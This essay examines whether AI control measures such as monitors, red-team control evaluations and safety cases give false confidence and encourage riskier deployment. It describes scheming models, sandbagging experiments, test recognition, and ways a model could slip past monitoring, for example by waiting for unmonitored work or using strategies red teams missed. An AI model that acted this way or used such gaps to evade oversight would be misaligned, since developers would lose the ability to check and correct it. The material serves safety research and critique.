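# Whether AI control measures create false security and license riskier deployment

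## What AI control is, and the two worries about it

AI control is a branch of AI safety that works on safeguards designed to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the AI model intentionally tries to subvert them. Typical safeguards are monitoring the model's actions, limiting the data and tools it can reach, and having humans review its riskier steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the general case for the approach in 2024, and large developers have since adopted it. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published an "AI Control Roadmap" for the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) used inside Google. Two worries have accompanied this adoption. The first is that people may trust the safeguards more than the evidence justifies. The second is that this trust may become a reason to give more capable or less trusted models more to do.

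AI control is like the checks a bank places on its clerks. The bank tries to hire honest people, but it doesn't rely on their honesty alone. It requires a second person to approve large transfers, and an auditor reviews the books afterwards. These checks protect the bank whether or not a given clerk is honest, so it doesn't have to be sure of his honesty before letting him handle money. Alignment, the older and larger field, is like the effort to hire honest clerks, because it tries to give the model the right goals.

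*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of its roadmap, uses nearly the same image, treating an untrusted agent as a rogue employee who already has access to the office. However, Kahn (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that an agent might act far faster and on a larger scale than any single rogue employee. A bank can also set a clerk's permissions according to his job, whereas one agent may do the work of several jobs within minutes.

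### The founding argument

Control mainly guards against scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Scheming is hard to test for because a model that behaves well may be aligned, or may be scheming and waiting for a better moment to act. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, concluded that known techniques could not tell the two apart. They proposed that developers not rely on this distinction for safety, but assume that any model capable enough to scheme may be hostile and ask whether it could get away with serious harm.

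This replaces a question about the model's motives with one about its ability, which is easier to measure. Developers measure it with a control evaluation, in which a red team of people or models plays the part of a subversive model and tries to get past the safeguards. The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. A bank could run a similar test by paying a professional thief to try to rob it with full knowledge of the alarms. If the thief fails, a dishonest clerk probably would too.

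That inference holds only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model. Redwood Research expected this to be achievable for the first really useful systems, because the team has more time to think than the model, knows more about the safeguards and can learn from its failures, whereas a model that fails once and gets caught is in a much worse position.

Developers already ran a simpler test, which checks whether a model can do dangerous things at all. If it can't, the developer can make an inability claim, meaning a claim that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Redwood Research treats such tests as a special case of control evaluation, one with no safeguards. Control matters once the model has those capabilities.

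The two lines of defence combine in a simple way. For a schemer to cause a catastrophe, alignment must have failed and control must fail as well:

risk from scheming = P(the model schemes) × P(catastrophe, given that it schemes)

Alignment work tries to lower the chance that a model schemes, and control tries to lower the chance of catastrophe if it does. A control evaluation estimates only the second, and the founders of the field warned against taking that estimate at face value. They wrote that if an evaluation directly indicated a chance of catastrophe below 1%, the real figure given scheming would be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might have failed. This range is their judgement, not a measurement, but a correction that large would considerably raise the estimate of total risk. If the chance that the model schemes is one in ten (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic),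 a measured 1% gives a total risk of 0.1%, and the corrected range gives 0.5% to 2%.

They also claimed only that control could work for the first AI systems able to reduce the danger from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research. They did not think it could contain arbitrarily powerful models, because the people and weaker models checking them would fall too far behind. *The Case Against AI Control Research* criticizes this narrow focus on intentional subversion by early systems. Control is indeed a narrower standard than safety, since a developer could meet it in full and still suffer a disaster that no model intended.

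### How a test result reaches a decision

A passed test has an effect only when someone relies on it, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers or regulators can base important decisions on safety cases, including whether to deploy. A control claim, made in a safety case or a company's risk report, is the statement that safeguards would prevent harm from a misaligned model. A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because a model with that ability might behave differently once the test is over.

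Several developers have also published safety frameworks, rules that link model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. Google DeepMind labels its roadmap version 0.1 and, according to Kahn, hopes to add it to its Frontier Safety Framework once the roadmap matures. Control, now an engineering practice, would then become part of the rules on what the company may do with a model.

Much of this concerns internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. An internal agent may work on the company's own code and safety research, so a scheming model would have valuable work to sabotage, and few outsiders would be able to notice. Redwood Research therefore wanted developers to commit to using control measures internally too, on every model that might plausibly be capable of scheming, until they had an extremely solid argument that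 the model was aligned.

Writers on governance sometimes use "control" more broadly. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) apply it to any technical or managerial means of preventing failure before or during operation, in simple machines as well as AI. They class red-teaming as "oversight", because a test only finds weaknesses, which someone must then fix. Under either definition, a control evaluation gives no protection by itself, and its value depends on what people do with the result.

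### False security and the licensing effect

False security is having more confidence in safeguards than the evidence supports. A company can have it without changing anything it does. Manheim and Homewood describe an old form of it, in which a person approves decisions that an automated process has in effect already made. This provides "a veneer of human oversight", and anyone who counts the approval as a safeguard overestimates how safe the system is.

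People can trust a control evaluation more than the evidence justifies in two ways. They can overestimate the red team, or they can assume that the test results will hold in real use. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a proposal to American defence, intelligence and standards bodies, asks for evidence that the red team was at least as good at subverting the safeguards as a misaligned model could be, and that the safeguards will probably do no worse in real use than in the test. The alignment researcher Jan Leike doubts that anyone can yet be sure the red team was good enough. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* he asks how a developer would know that the team had thought of every strategy, or had drawn out the model's full abilities, especially on vague tasks such as sabotaging research. If the estimate of those abilities is wrong, he argues, the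 safeguards may have added very little safety.

The licensing effect is the extra risk a developer takes because it believes its safeguards work. Economists call the general pattern, in which people take more risks in an activity when it is made safer, risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that this behaviour usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology but does not eliminate it, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. It suggests that AI may differ because companies will take on more risk to outcompete their rivals.

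Control is also meant to allow wider deployment. Leike gives two reasons to build it: to use models that are not sufficiently aligned, and to have a further safeguard in case models are less aligned than their developers think. He finds the safeguard compelling, since monitors are cheap and have "basically no downside". He thinks using insufficiently aligned models would be hard to make work, because it requires more confidence than current tests can provide. Shah and Flynn want control for both purposes. They present it as an added layer in case alignment is imperfect, and describe a system that widens an agent's permissions as its behaviour earns trust, with the stated aim to "confidently deploy capable AI today".

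Redwood Research's 2024 essay strongly preferred that companies have both lines of defence, but allowed that in some circumstances, such as when inaction carries massive risk, a company should deploy a model it knows to be catastrophically misaligned and rely on control alone. It also counted catching a scheming model as a success, largely because a shutdown would then become far more likely. A later Redwood post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, considers a developer that keeps using the model after catching it. Its author suspects that keeping mostly the same safeguards and learning from each escape attempt caught would add only one to five times the risk the developer had already run before the catch.

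### Four combinations

A developer's belief and conduct can vary separately, so there are four cases. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that a coding agent, at its present level of use, would make 100 harmful attempts a year, all of which would succeed without safeguards. The developer installs safeguards, tests them and announces a miss rate of 1%. The true rate may be 1% or 10%, and the developer may keep the agent's workload the same or expand it twentyfold.

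| | Use stays as it was (100 attempts) | Use grows twentyfold (2,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence accurate (true miss rate 1%) | 1 attempt succeeds | 20 attempts succeed |
| Confidence excessive (true miss rate 10%) | 10 attempts succeed | 200 attempts succeed |

The simplest case is a company that adds a monitor to an assistant its programmers already use, judges accurately how much protection the monitor provides, and gives the assistant no new powers. The company is then safer than before.

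Expanding deployment can be sensible when confidence in the safeguards is accurate. A bank that raises a clerk's transfer limit because the second signature catches fraud is using its safeguard well, and a developer that lets a well-monitored agent change live systems may be doing the same. In the table, the developer gets twenty times the work with a fifth of the original harm, but that is still twenty times the harm it would have had with the safeguards and no expansion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the work and on how bad a single successful harmful action would be. If the result would be a catastrophe, even one may be too many.

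Now suppose the developer overrates the monitor, but the agent only drafts notes that an employee rewrites. The developer allowed this because the model is too weak to do serious damage, so the decision depends on the inability claim, and the mistake about the monitor does little harm. False security is harmless in this way only while no decision depends on it. That includes decisions that leave the agent's duties unchanged, such as canceling an audit because the company trusts the monitor.

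Both worries come true when the same mistaken belief persuades the developer to give a more capable, less trusted model access to live systems. In the table, the harm is then double what it was with no safeguards. Total harm stays below that unprotected level as long as the growth in attempts, multiplied by the true miss rate, is less than one. A developer that believes the miss rate is 1% thinks attempts can grow a hundredfold before harm reaches that level, but if the true rate is 10%, they can grow only tenfold. This calculation assumes that attempts rise in proportion to use and that each does equal damage, so a move into more sensitive work would make the actual harm greater than calculated.

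### What evidence would bear on each worry

Establishing false security requires comparing a control claim with independent evidence or review. An outside reviewer may find that the tests support less than the developer concluded. A new red team may succeed where the first one failed, or safeguards may fail in use more often than the measured miss rate implied. The comparison can also show that a developer was not overconfident, if the developer stated wide margins of error and later results fell within them.

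Monitoring figures can mislead. Shah and Flynn name three that Google DeepMind tracks: coverage (the fraction of the agents' traffic that is monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response. If recall refers only to monitored traffic, and misaligned behaviour is spread evenly across all traffic, a system with 80% coverage and 90% recall catches 72% of that behaviour. A long record of catches can also mislead. The company's prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding tasks, and most of what it flagged came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to reach a user's goal. Catching such errors is useful, but agents that make them don't try to hide them, so these catches are weak evidence that the monitor would catch a model that hides its behaviour.

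Testing for the licensing effect requires evidence about developers' decisions, especially what they would have done without the safeguards. Wide deployment alongside strong safeguards is weak evidence, because careful and reckless companies could both show that pattern. Stronger evidence would be a safety framework that permits a use only if certain safeguards are in place, or a company that held a model back and released it once a control test went well. A developer that would have deployed anyway to keep up with rivals has taken no extra risk because of control, and even a mediocre safeguard is an improvement in that case. Companies' responses to safeguard failures, several of which occurred in 2026, help show whether they deployed because of the safeguards. A company that withdraws the model's access was probably relying on the safeguard, while one that changes nothing probably had other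 reasons to deploy.

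## From a passed control test to a claim of safety

A control evaluation measures how often safeguards fail in a test. To use the result as a reason for deploying a model, a developer has to argue that it also gives an upper limit on the risk in real use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) proposed three arguments that a safety case could make about scheming, including control and inability arguments. In early 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and Redwood Research published a much more detailed sketch of a safety case based on control.

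Korbak (2025), in *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk by the sketch's lead author, took as his example an AI agent that helps with programming inside the company that built it. The agent can read secrets such as the design of the company's newest models, and the danger is that it leaks them to the public internet. The top claim, which is the conclusion that the rest of the case has to support, is that the chance of a leak with the safeguards in place is at most 1%. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

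1. The safeguards stopped the red team often enough.
2. The red team was at least as capable as the real model.
3. The test setting was no easier to defend than the real one, and the company will use the same safeguards that it tested.
4. So harm in deployment is unlikely enough to accept.

A strong red team and a difficult setting make the measured figure an upper limit on the real risk. Without them, the figure applies only to the test that produced it.

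### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to give a coding assistant access to all its files, including a secret product design. Another AI model will monitor what the assistant does, and staff will review anything suspicious. The company's top claim is that, even if the assistant is a schemer, the chance that it leaks the design within a year is at most 1%.

To test this, the red team thinks up ways to leak the design, and the company prepares coding tasks that offer good opportunities to try them. The red team then instructs or trains a substitute model to attack, and the company runs it on these tasks with the safeguards on and a dummy design in place of the real one. Ten of 2,000 attempts succeed, so the miss rate is 0.5%.

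The company still has to turn a rate per attempt into a risk per year. It promises to shut the assistant down the first time it catches a leak attempt. If it catches every failed attempt, a scheming assistant has only one try, so the chance of a leak over the year is 0.5%. That is below the 1% limit, with some room for sampling error and small differences between the test and real use.

However, the result depends heavily on the promise. If the company kept the assistant running after each catch, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1.5% after three attempts and 39% after a hundred. The top claim would then be false, even though the safeguards hadn't changed. The red team's test can't show whether managers would shut down a tool their programmers had come to depend on.

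### How each step can fail

The claim that the safeguards stopped enough attacks depends on the count of successful attempts and on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The count can mislead if leaking a dummy design is easier to detect than leaking a real one. The judgement can also be wrong when the count is right. A 1% limit may look strict for one assistant, but if the company runs ten, each with an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks is nearly 10%. The estimate for a single assistant then doesn't justify deploying all ten.

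The main evidence that the red team was capable enough is what the company let it do. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes a generous approach, which assumes that the model constantly tries to subvert the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, plans very well and can coordinate with its copies. The red team may study the kinds of task the model will meet and refine its attacks in advance, but it doesn't see the exact tasks in the final test. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key.

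Korbak wants the red team to be only slightly stronger than the model. He argues that a far stronger red team would require unnecessarily expensive safeguards, which companies are less likely to use. But the control claim then depends on the developer's estimate of the model's abilities, and a developer that underestimates those abilities will handicap the red team too much. Redwood Research sees a related danger in arguments that rely on a model's weaknesses, because those weaknesses are hard to measure. A developer could deliberately mislead others, or it could run several weak experiments and fool itself with the few that happened to look safe.

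Even a strong red team may miss a strategy that the real model finds. Suppose the company's red team overlooked a strategy that leaks the design 30% of the time. A scheming assistant that knew of this strategy would use it, so the chance of a leak would be 30%. Another 2,000 attempts using the old strategies would only make the red team's wrong estimate more precise. Asked about this after his talk, Korbak said that the red team's search should be more or less exhaustive, a demanding standard. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* calls for future safety cases to specify at least the deployment environment, the safeguards and the limits on the red team, so that critics can build concrete counterarguments.

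*Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, an essay written for a job application to UK AISI, gives a useful condition: any AI that could get past the monitoring in real use must also be able to do so in the experiment. The best support for this would be a test on a close copy of the real system. The essay observed that control experiments still used toy environments, so early safety cases might have to rely mainly on common sense or comparisons with humans to argue that the real system was no easier to compromise than the test version.

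In the company's case, each test task might last an hour, while the real assistant works on the same code for months. An attack spread in small steps over many weeks could never appear in the test. The 0.5% would then be accurate for hour-long attacks but provide almost no evidence about slow ones. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on how the rules of a deployment affect the safety of groups of AI agents, concludes that developers can reuse a red-teaming procedure in a new deployment but not its earlier results, so they must run it again there. The paper also calls for new certification after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the deployment's rules. A company that replaces its assistant's model every few months would therefore have to repeat the test each time.

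The company must also keep the tested safeguards running. Logs and regular outside audits can provide evidence of this, but according to the essay, internal use would be especially hard to track because some employees need more direct access to a model for training or research. Suppose a tenth of the assistant's work bypasses the monitor, and every leak attempt in that unmonitored work succeeds. If the assistant makes its one attempt at a random moment, the chance of a leak rises from 0.5% to about 10%. If it can recognise unmonitored work and wait for it, a leak is almost certain.

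### How the doubts combine

A company's safety argument can look complete even if the company is unsure about every step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the confidence people should have in the claim. They give the example of a weather forecaster who may predict sunshine all day tomorrow but know from past results that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The claim that "the chance of a leak is at most 1%" is also a forecast, and the people deciding on deployment need to know how reliable it is.

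Suppose the company is 90% confident in each of four assumptions: the count is meaningful, the red team was strong enough, the setting was hard enough, and the safeguards will stay on. If these are independent, its confidence that all four hold is only about 66%. If the true chance of a leak is 20% whenever any of them fails, the overall chance is about 7%, or fourteen times the measured figure. These invented numbers illustrate how a measured risk below 1% could become several percent, as the founders of the field warned.

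Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a real safety-case template, an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in a conclusion with seven components required 99.3% confidence in each one, assuming that the components were independent and that the conclusion needed all of them. They doubted that developers could reach that level, particularly where a component involves a judgement about the future, but noted that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence.

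The doubts in a control argument are probably not independent. A model much more capable than its developer realised could both outdo the red team and exploit differences between the test and real use. The chance that all four claims hold is therefore higher than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, but if one claim fails, others are likely to fail too. A developer with two arguments for safety should check whether both depend on the same estimate of the model's abilities.

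### Why the authors found it harder than expected

Josh Clymer, a co-author of the sketch, once thought of a control evaluation as a "magical box" into which a developer would put a red team, the safeguards and some computing power, and get back a reliable limit on risk. He explained why he changed his mind in *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, published by Redwood Research in January 2025.

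To use a control test in a safety case, developers have to decide how far the red team may modify the model, which harmless events should stand in for real disasters, and how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. The choice of tasks also depends on the attacks the developer has in mind, since an attack that needs a particular kind of file can't appear in a test without such files. Clymer didn't think experiments could settle all these questions, so he expected safety cases to include many judgement calls.

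He also thought that control was considered robust mainly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers". He expected people to be very uncertain about their safeguards once AI systems approached the best human talent and worked at great speed. The comfortable margin in early control tests therefore came partly from the models' weakness. That margin shrinks as models improve, so a developer that relies on an old test result will have less protection than it thinks.

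Clymer still found the exercise worthwhile. It convinced him, for instance, that it is important to divide up AI systems' work and restrict communication between them. He recommended that every leading AI company have at least one person thinking through the details of safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's deployed models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that this work had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises missed.

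In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism, that AI safety cases rely too much on tests shortly before deployment. In aerospace, they write, engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

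This criticism applies only partly to control, which doesn't rely on how well the developer trained the model. But the history of the monitor, the review process and the staff who run them still matters. Evidence about who designed these safeguards, how the staff handle mistakes and whether managers listen to them could support the claim that the safeguards will keep working, which the red team's score alone can't do. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that existing work uses rigorous evaluation methods, and they want to include those methods in a safety case that covers the system's whole life.

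### Why the argument may not extend to superhuman models

Korbak and his co-authors divide models into five levels by how capable they would be as schemers, and adjust the red team to match. At the lowest levels, the safety case depends mainly on showing what the model can't do. As models improve, the case depends more and more on the control evaluation.

| Level | What the model can do | What the red team may do |
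|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form misaligned goals in response to its immediate context, such as conflicting instructions | Instruct a substitute model to attack |
| 2 | Deliberately obscure its written reasoning | Train substitutes to hide their reasoning |
| 3 | Keep consistent goals formed during training and coordinate with copies of itself | Train substitutes to follow general attack strategies |
| 4 | Reason without writing its reasoning down | Train substitutes to use any attack strategy |
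| 5 | Outperform human experts in every field of thought | Try to use superhuman AI helpers, with no guarantee that this is enough |

Korbak thinks a developer can't make a control safety case at level 5 without a research breakthrough. The argument needs the red team to find attacks at least as good as the model's own, but at this level, by definition, human experts would miss some of them. Adding weaker AI systems that the team trusts wouldn't be enough to find the rest. A more powerful helper might find them, but it might also be scheming and withhold the best ones. The humans couldn't tell, because they couldn't think of those attacks themselves.

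The limit may arrive gradually. A member of Korbak's audience pointed out that AI abilities are uneven, so a model might find attacks that its red team can't while it is still worse than humans at many other things. Korbak agreed and added that developers should worry about a single missed strategy. So a developer can't treat the argument as sound just because its model isn't yet superhuman overall.

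The safeguards might also remain useful after the argument fails. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks control techniques would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models. But a developer that can't measure the reduction shouldn't quote a precise figure for the risk that remains. For systems whose actions humans can't easily judge, UK AISI has looked at another kind of safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explores having a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's work. This kind of case argues that training has made the model aligned, so it would support a different claim from a control case.

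### What a true control claim leaves out

Even if every step of the company's argument is correct, a lot can still go wrong, because the top claim covers only leaks that the assistant causes on purpose. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction and delete customer records. An employee might use it to copy the design for a competitor. The assistant might also deliberately plant a fault in the company's software, which is subversion but not a leak.

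Safeguards can protect against more than the safety claim covers. A monitor may flag a mass deletion whether it is sabotage or a mistake, and *Near and medium term AI control safety cases* argues that a limit on the damage a model can do should hold even if a malicious user makes it misbehave. But the company's red team tested the monitor only on deliberate leaks, so the 0.5% miss rate is no evidence of how often it would catch an honest error. A careless manager could easily assume that the rate covers both.

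The most serious problem that control tests leave out may be research by an AI system that is persuasive but wrong. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that early powerful AI systems are unlikely to cause the main catastrophe themselves. He expects the greater danger to come from later, superintelligent systems, which companies will try to make safe using research done by the earlier ones. That research may look right at first and still be wrong. Nobody can safely test it by building a superintelligence, so a company may believe it has solved the problem, build one, and discover the mistake too late.

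None of this requires a scheming model. An AI system might flatter its users with clever arguments for the alignment team's favourite ideas. If the researchers ask it to criticise its own proposal, it might produce reassuring arguments with subtle flaws, since these are easier to find than a real solution. Wentworth also imagines someone examining the system and correctly concluding that it isn't scheming, even though its answer to the alignment problem is wrong. Similarly, the company's coding assistant might never try to leak anything, yet write a safety analysis that everyone accepts without noticing a fatal error. A true control claim would then contribute to false security if people took it as a reason to trust the analysis.

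Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but that it didn't persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early scheming systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is "quite robustly good" for reducing risk. He admitted that he had not justified a numerical estimate of the problem's importance, partly because this would require forecasting events in detail, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building uncontrollable systems that they would otherwise have avoided. He also said that getting useful research out of scheming models is part of control, though the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler.

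Wentworth considers estimates of 2% to 20% sensible for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but he believes most of the total danger lies elsewhere. Eight months after the exchange, he wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but hadn't debated it. He expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Resolving this would affect how much effort control deserves, but it wouldn't widen what a control claim covers. Shlegeris suggests studying separately how to get useful research from models that aren't scheming, because that calls for somewhat different techniques.

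## Why red-team tests can miss new strategies

A red team may fail to get past the safeguards because they are strong or because the team never tried the attack that would have worked. The score is the same in both cases. Running more attempts corrects only some of the errors that make a score misleading.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and the safeguards stop every one. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it were 1%, the safeguards would have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore take 1% as the upper limit, with 95% confidence. For n independent attempts with no successes, the general rule is:

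95% upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

To support a limit of 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 clean attempts, and for one in a million it needs about 3 million.

The attempts have to be independent, and attacks often aren't. If the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the team has tested only ten ideas. If all ten fail, as many as 26% of such ideas could still work.

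Engineers met the same problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what people can conclude from a program that has never failed. An engineer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running another 1,000 hours before its first failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 300 clean attacks give roughly even odds that the next 300 will also be clean. A much stronger claim needs good evidence from outside the test.

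That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers of ordinary software can study what users do and imitate it, but a scheming model would choose its attacks, so the developer would have no record of typical use to work from.

Testing also finds rare weaknesses last. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can live with such faults because they almost never encounter them, but a schemer might search for a rare weakness and then use it every time.

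The 3/n rule doesn't cover kinds of attack that the team never tried. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a procedure in which the developer gets the model to perform as well as it can on stand-in tasks, then extrapolates from the results to the real risk. Statistics used in that extrapolation can't account for an attack that the tasks or the red team left out.

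To see how much this matters, suppose the developer accepts the 1% limit for the strategies it tested, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will use an untested kind of strategy that succeeds half the time. The overall miss rate is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Nearly all of this comes from the untested strategy. If the team ran ten times as many clean attempts of the kinds already tested, the total would fall only to 5.1%.

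The 10% figure is invented, and no number of clean runs can reveal the real one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for making a rough estimate from a track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and people had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). So a red team that missed nothing important on five earlier models would have a 6/7 chance of doing as well on the sixth, and a 14% chance of missing something important. They thought the formula's assumptions were probably optimistic, because a new project may differ from the old ones. This concern is especially strong when the next model is more capable than any the red team has faced.

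### Choosing the safeguard that looks best

Developers rarely test one safeguard once. They try several versions and keep the one that does best, which makes the winning score too good.

A company might have 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and test them all on the same 100 attacks. Some will do better than others by luck. If their misses are independent, the best version will miss between 4 and 5 attacks on average. The company then adopts that version and reports a miss rate less than half the true one, though no one has been dishonest.

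The error would probably be smaller in practice, because the monitors' misses wouldn't be independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every version. Twenty similar monitors would likewise tend to miss the same difficult attacks. Their scores would then be closer together, so the best score would overstate that monitor's ability by less. For the same reason, running several monitors at once would add less protection than we would expect from their separate scores.

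The company can correct the selection error by testing the winning monitor on 100 attacks that nobody used in choosing it. Luck on these attacks played no part in the selection, so on average the monitor will miss ten. The company must keep these attacks away from the people adjusting the monitor. If they see the result, change the monitor and retest it on the same attacks, the new score will also be too good.

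Testing control measures on withheld attacks reveals whether they work only against the attacks used to develop them. But if the same red team writes both sets of attacks using the same ideas, any strategy it didn't think of will be missing from both, and the tests won't show whether the measures would stop it.

When an attack succeeds, the developer will change the monitor to stop it, but the change might open a new gap. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident in a repair to safety-critical software except to run it for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. A developer that changes its monitor after attempt 250 therefore shouldn't simply add the next 50 clean attempts to the earlier ones and claim 300.

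### Models that recognise the test or hold back

Control evaluations partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because the red team makes the model attack whether or not it recognises the test. But the result depends on whether the model attacks as well as it can.

Experiments show that some models recognise tests, but their results differ on how much this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions or control simulated robots, looked for suspicion of a test in the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. Suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes where the model gave one answer and 6% of those where it acted, saw the result and acted again. Three open-weight models behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. For one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 24% with suspicion and 39% without.

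If suspicion caused that whole difference and the model recognised every test, a developer would measure 24% in testing and then face 39% in use. But overall, awareness didn't appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, then guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and did it.

A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a test measures capabilities, and recommends that testers report these beliefs separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tests measured. So a developer can't use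 one awareness figure to correct every score.

Developers may also underestimate how often models recognise tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts this possibility in its 2026 risk report. Anthropic also accepts that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, which would weaken confidence that the models can't exploit gaps in it. The company has made its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, and it plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring during deployment.

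Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. According to Kumari, Anthropic's report gives two broad reasons for it. A misaligned model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of deployment or to face less monitoring, while another model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly. The second reason is a problem for red teams because it means that even a well-meaning model may be a poor substitute for a scheming one.

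*Propensities Please* (2026) tested how a model's beliefs affect sandbagging. The researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions and told it in a note that they would treat high scores as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. The researchers then trained it on invented documents to make it believe that the test had real consequences and that a high score would count against it, and the figure rose to 96%. Because the researchers created this belief, the result doesn't show how often models sandbag in normal testing, but it does show that a model can perform far below its ability on an ordinary task when it has a reason to.

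Sandbagging can also affect the people and systems that check a model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability in a test from holding back on safety work such as security review, monitoring or alignment research. A human or a weaker trusted model usually judges this safety work, often without knowing the right answer. A scheming helper that withholds its best attacks from the red team is holding back on safety work.

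It is hard to detect when a model is deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method doctors use to test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a test with four choices per question, someone who knows nothing should get about a quarter right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A control test also has no equivalent of the score expected from guessing, so a developer can't say what score a model would get if it were really trying and failing.

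The main remedy for sandbagging is to train the model to do the task well. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) reports experiments on how well this works. Redwood Research also recommends training, but on tasks where developers can verify good performance and with high-quality examples. A red team can meet these conditions only for strategies it already knows, since it can't provide examples of others. Redwood describes control evaluations as measuring how well a model subverts safeguards using "a particular provided strategy", so even a model that tries its hardest may leave other strategies untested.

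Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use safety engineering to explain how a misleading test can cause an accident. They treat the people running an AI system as a controller, like a driver who steers by watching the road. The controller chooses actions using a mental picture of how the system works and what the feedback means. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though every component works as designed.

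In one of their scenarios, the controller underestimates the AI's abilities because new ones have emerged or because the AI deliberately underperformed on tests. The safeguards then suit a weaker system than the one in use. In another, the AI behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and the controller believes it has verified the AI's alignment. The controller's understanding of the AI can also start out accurate and become outdated as the system changes, particularly if a long period without failures has made people complacent.

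Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues offer a table of such scenarios to help safety staff think of possible failures. The table could give a red team ideas it would otherwise miss, but they say they know of no hazard analysis method that can guarantee a complete list. They demonstrated the table on a hypothetical surveillance system, so their work shows how these failures could happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

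### Errors in the argument itself

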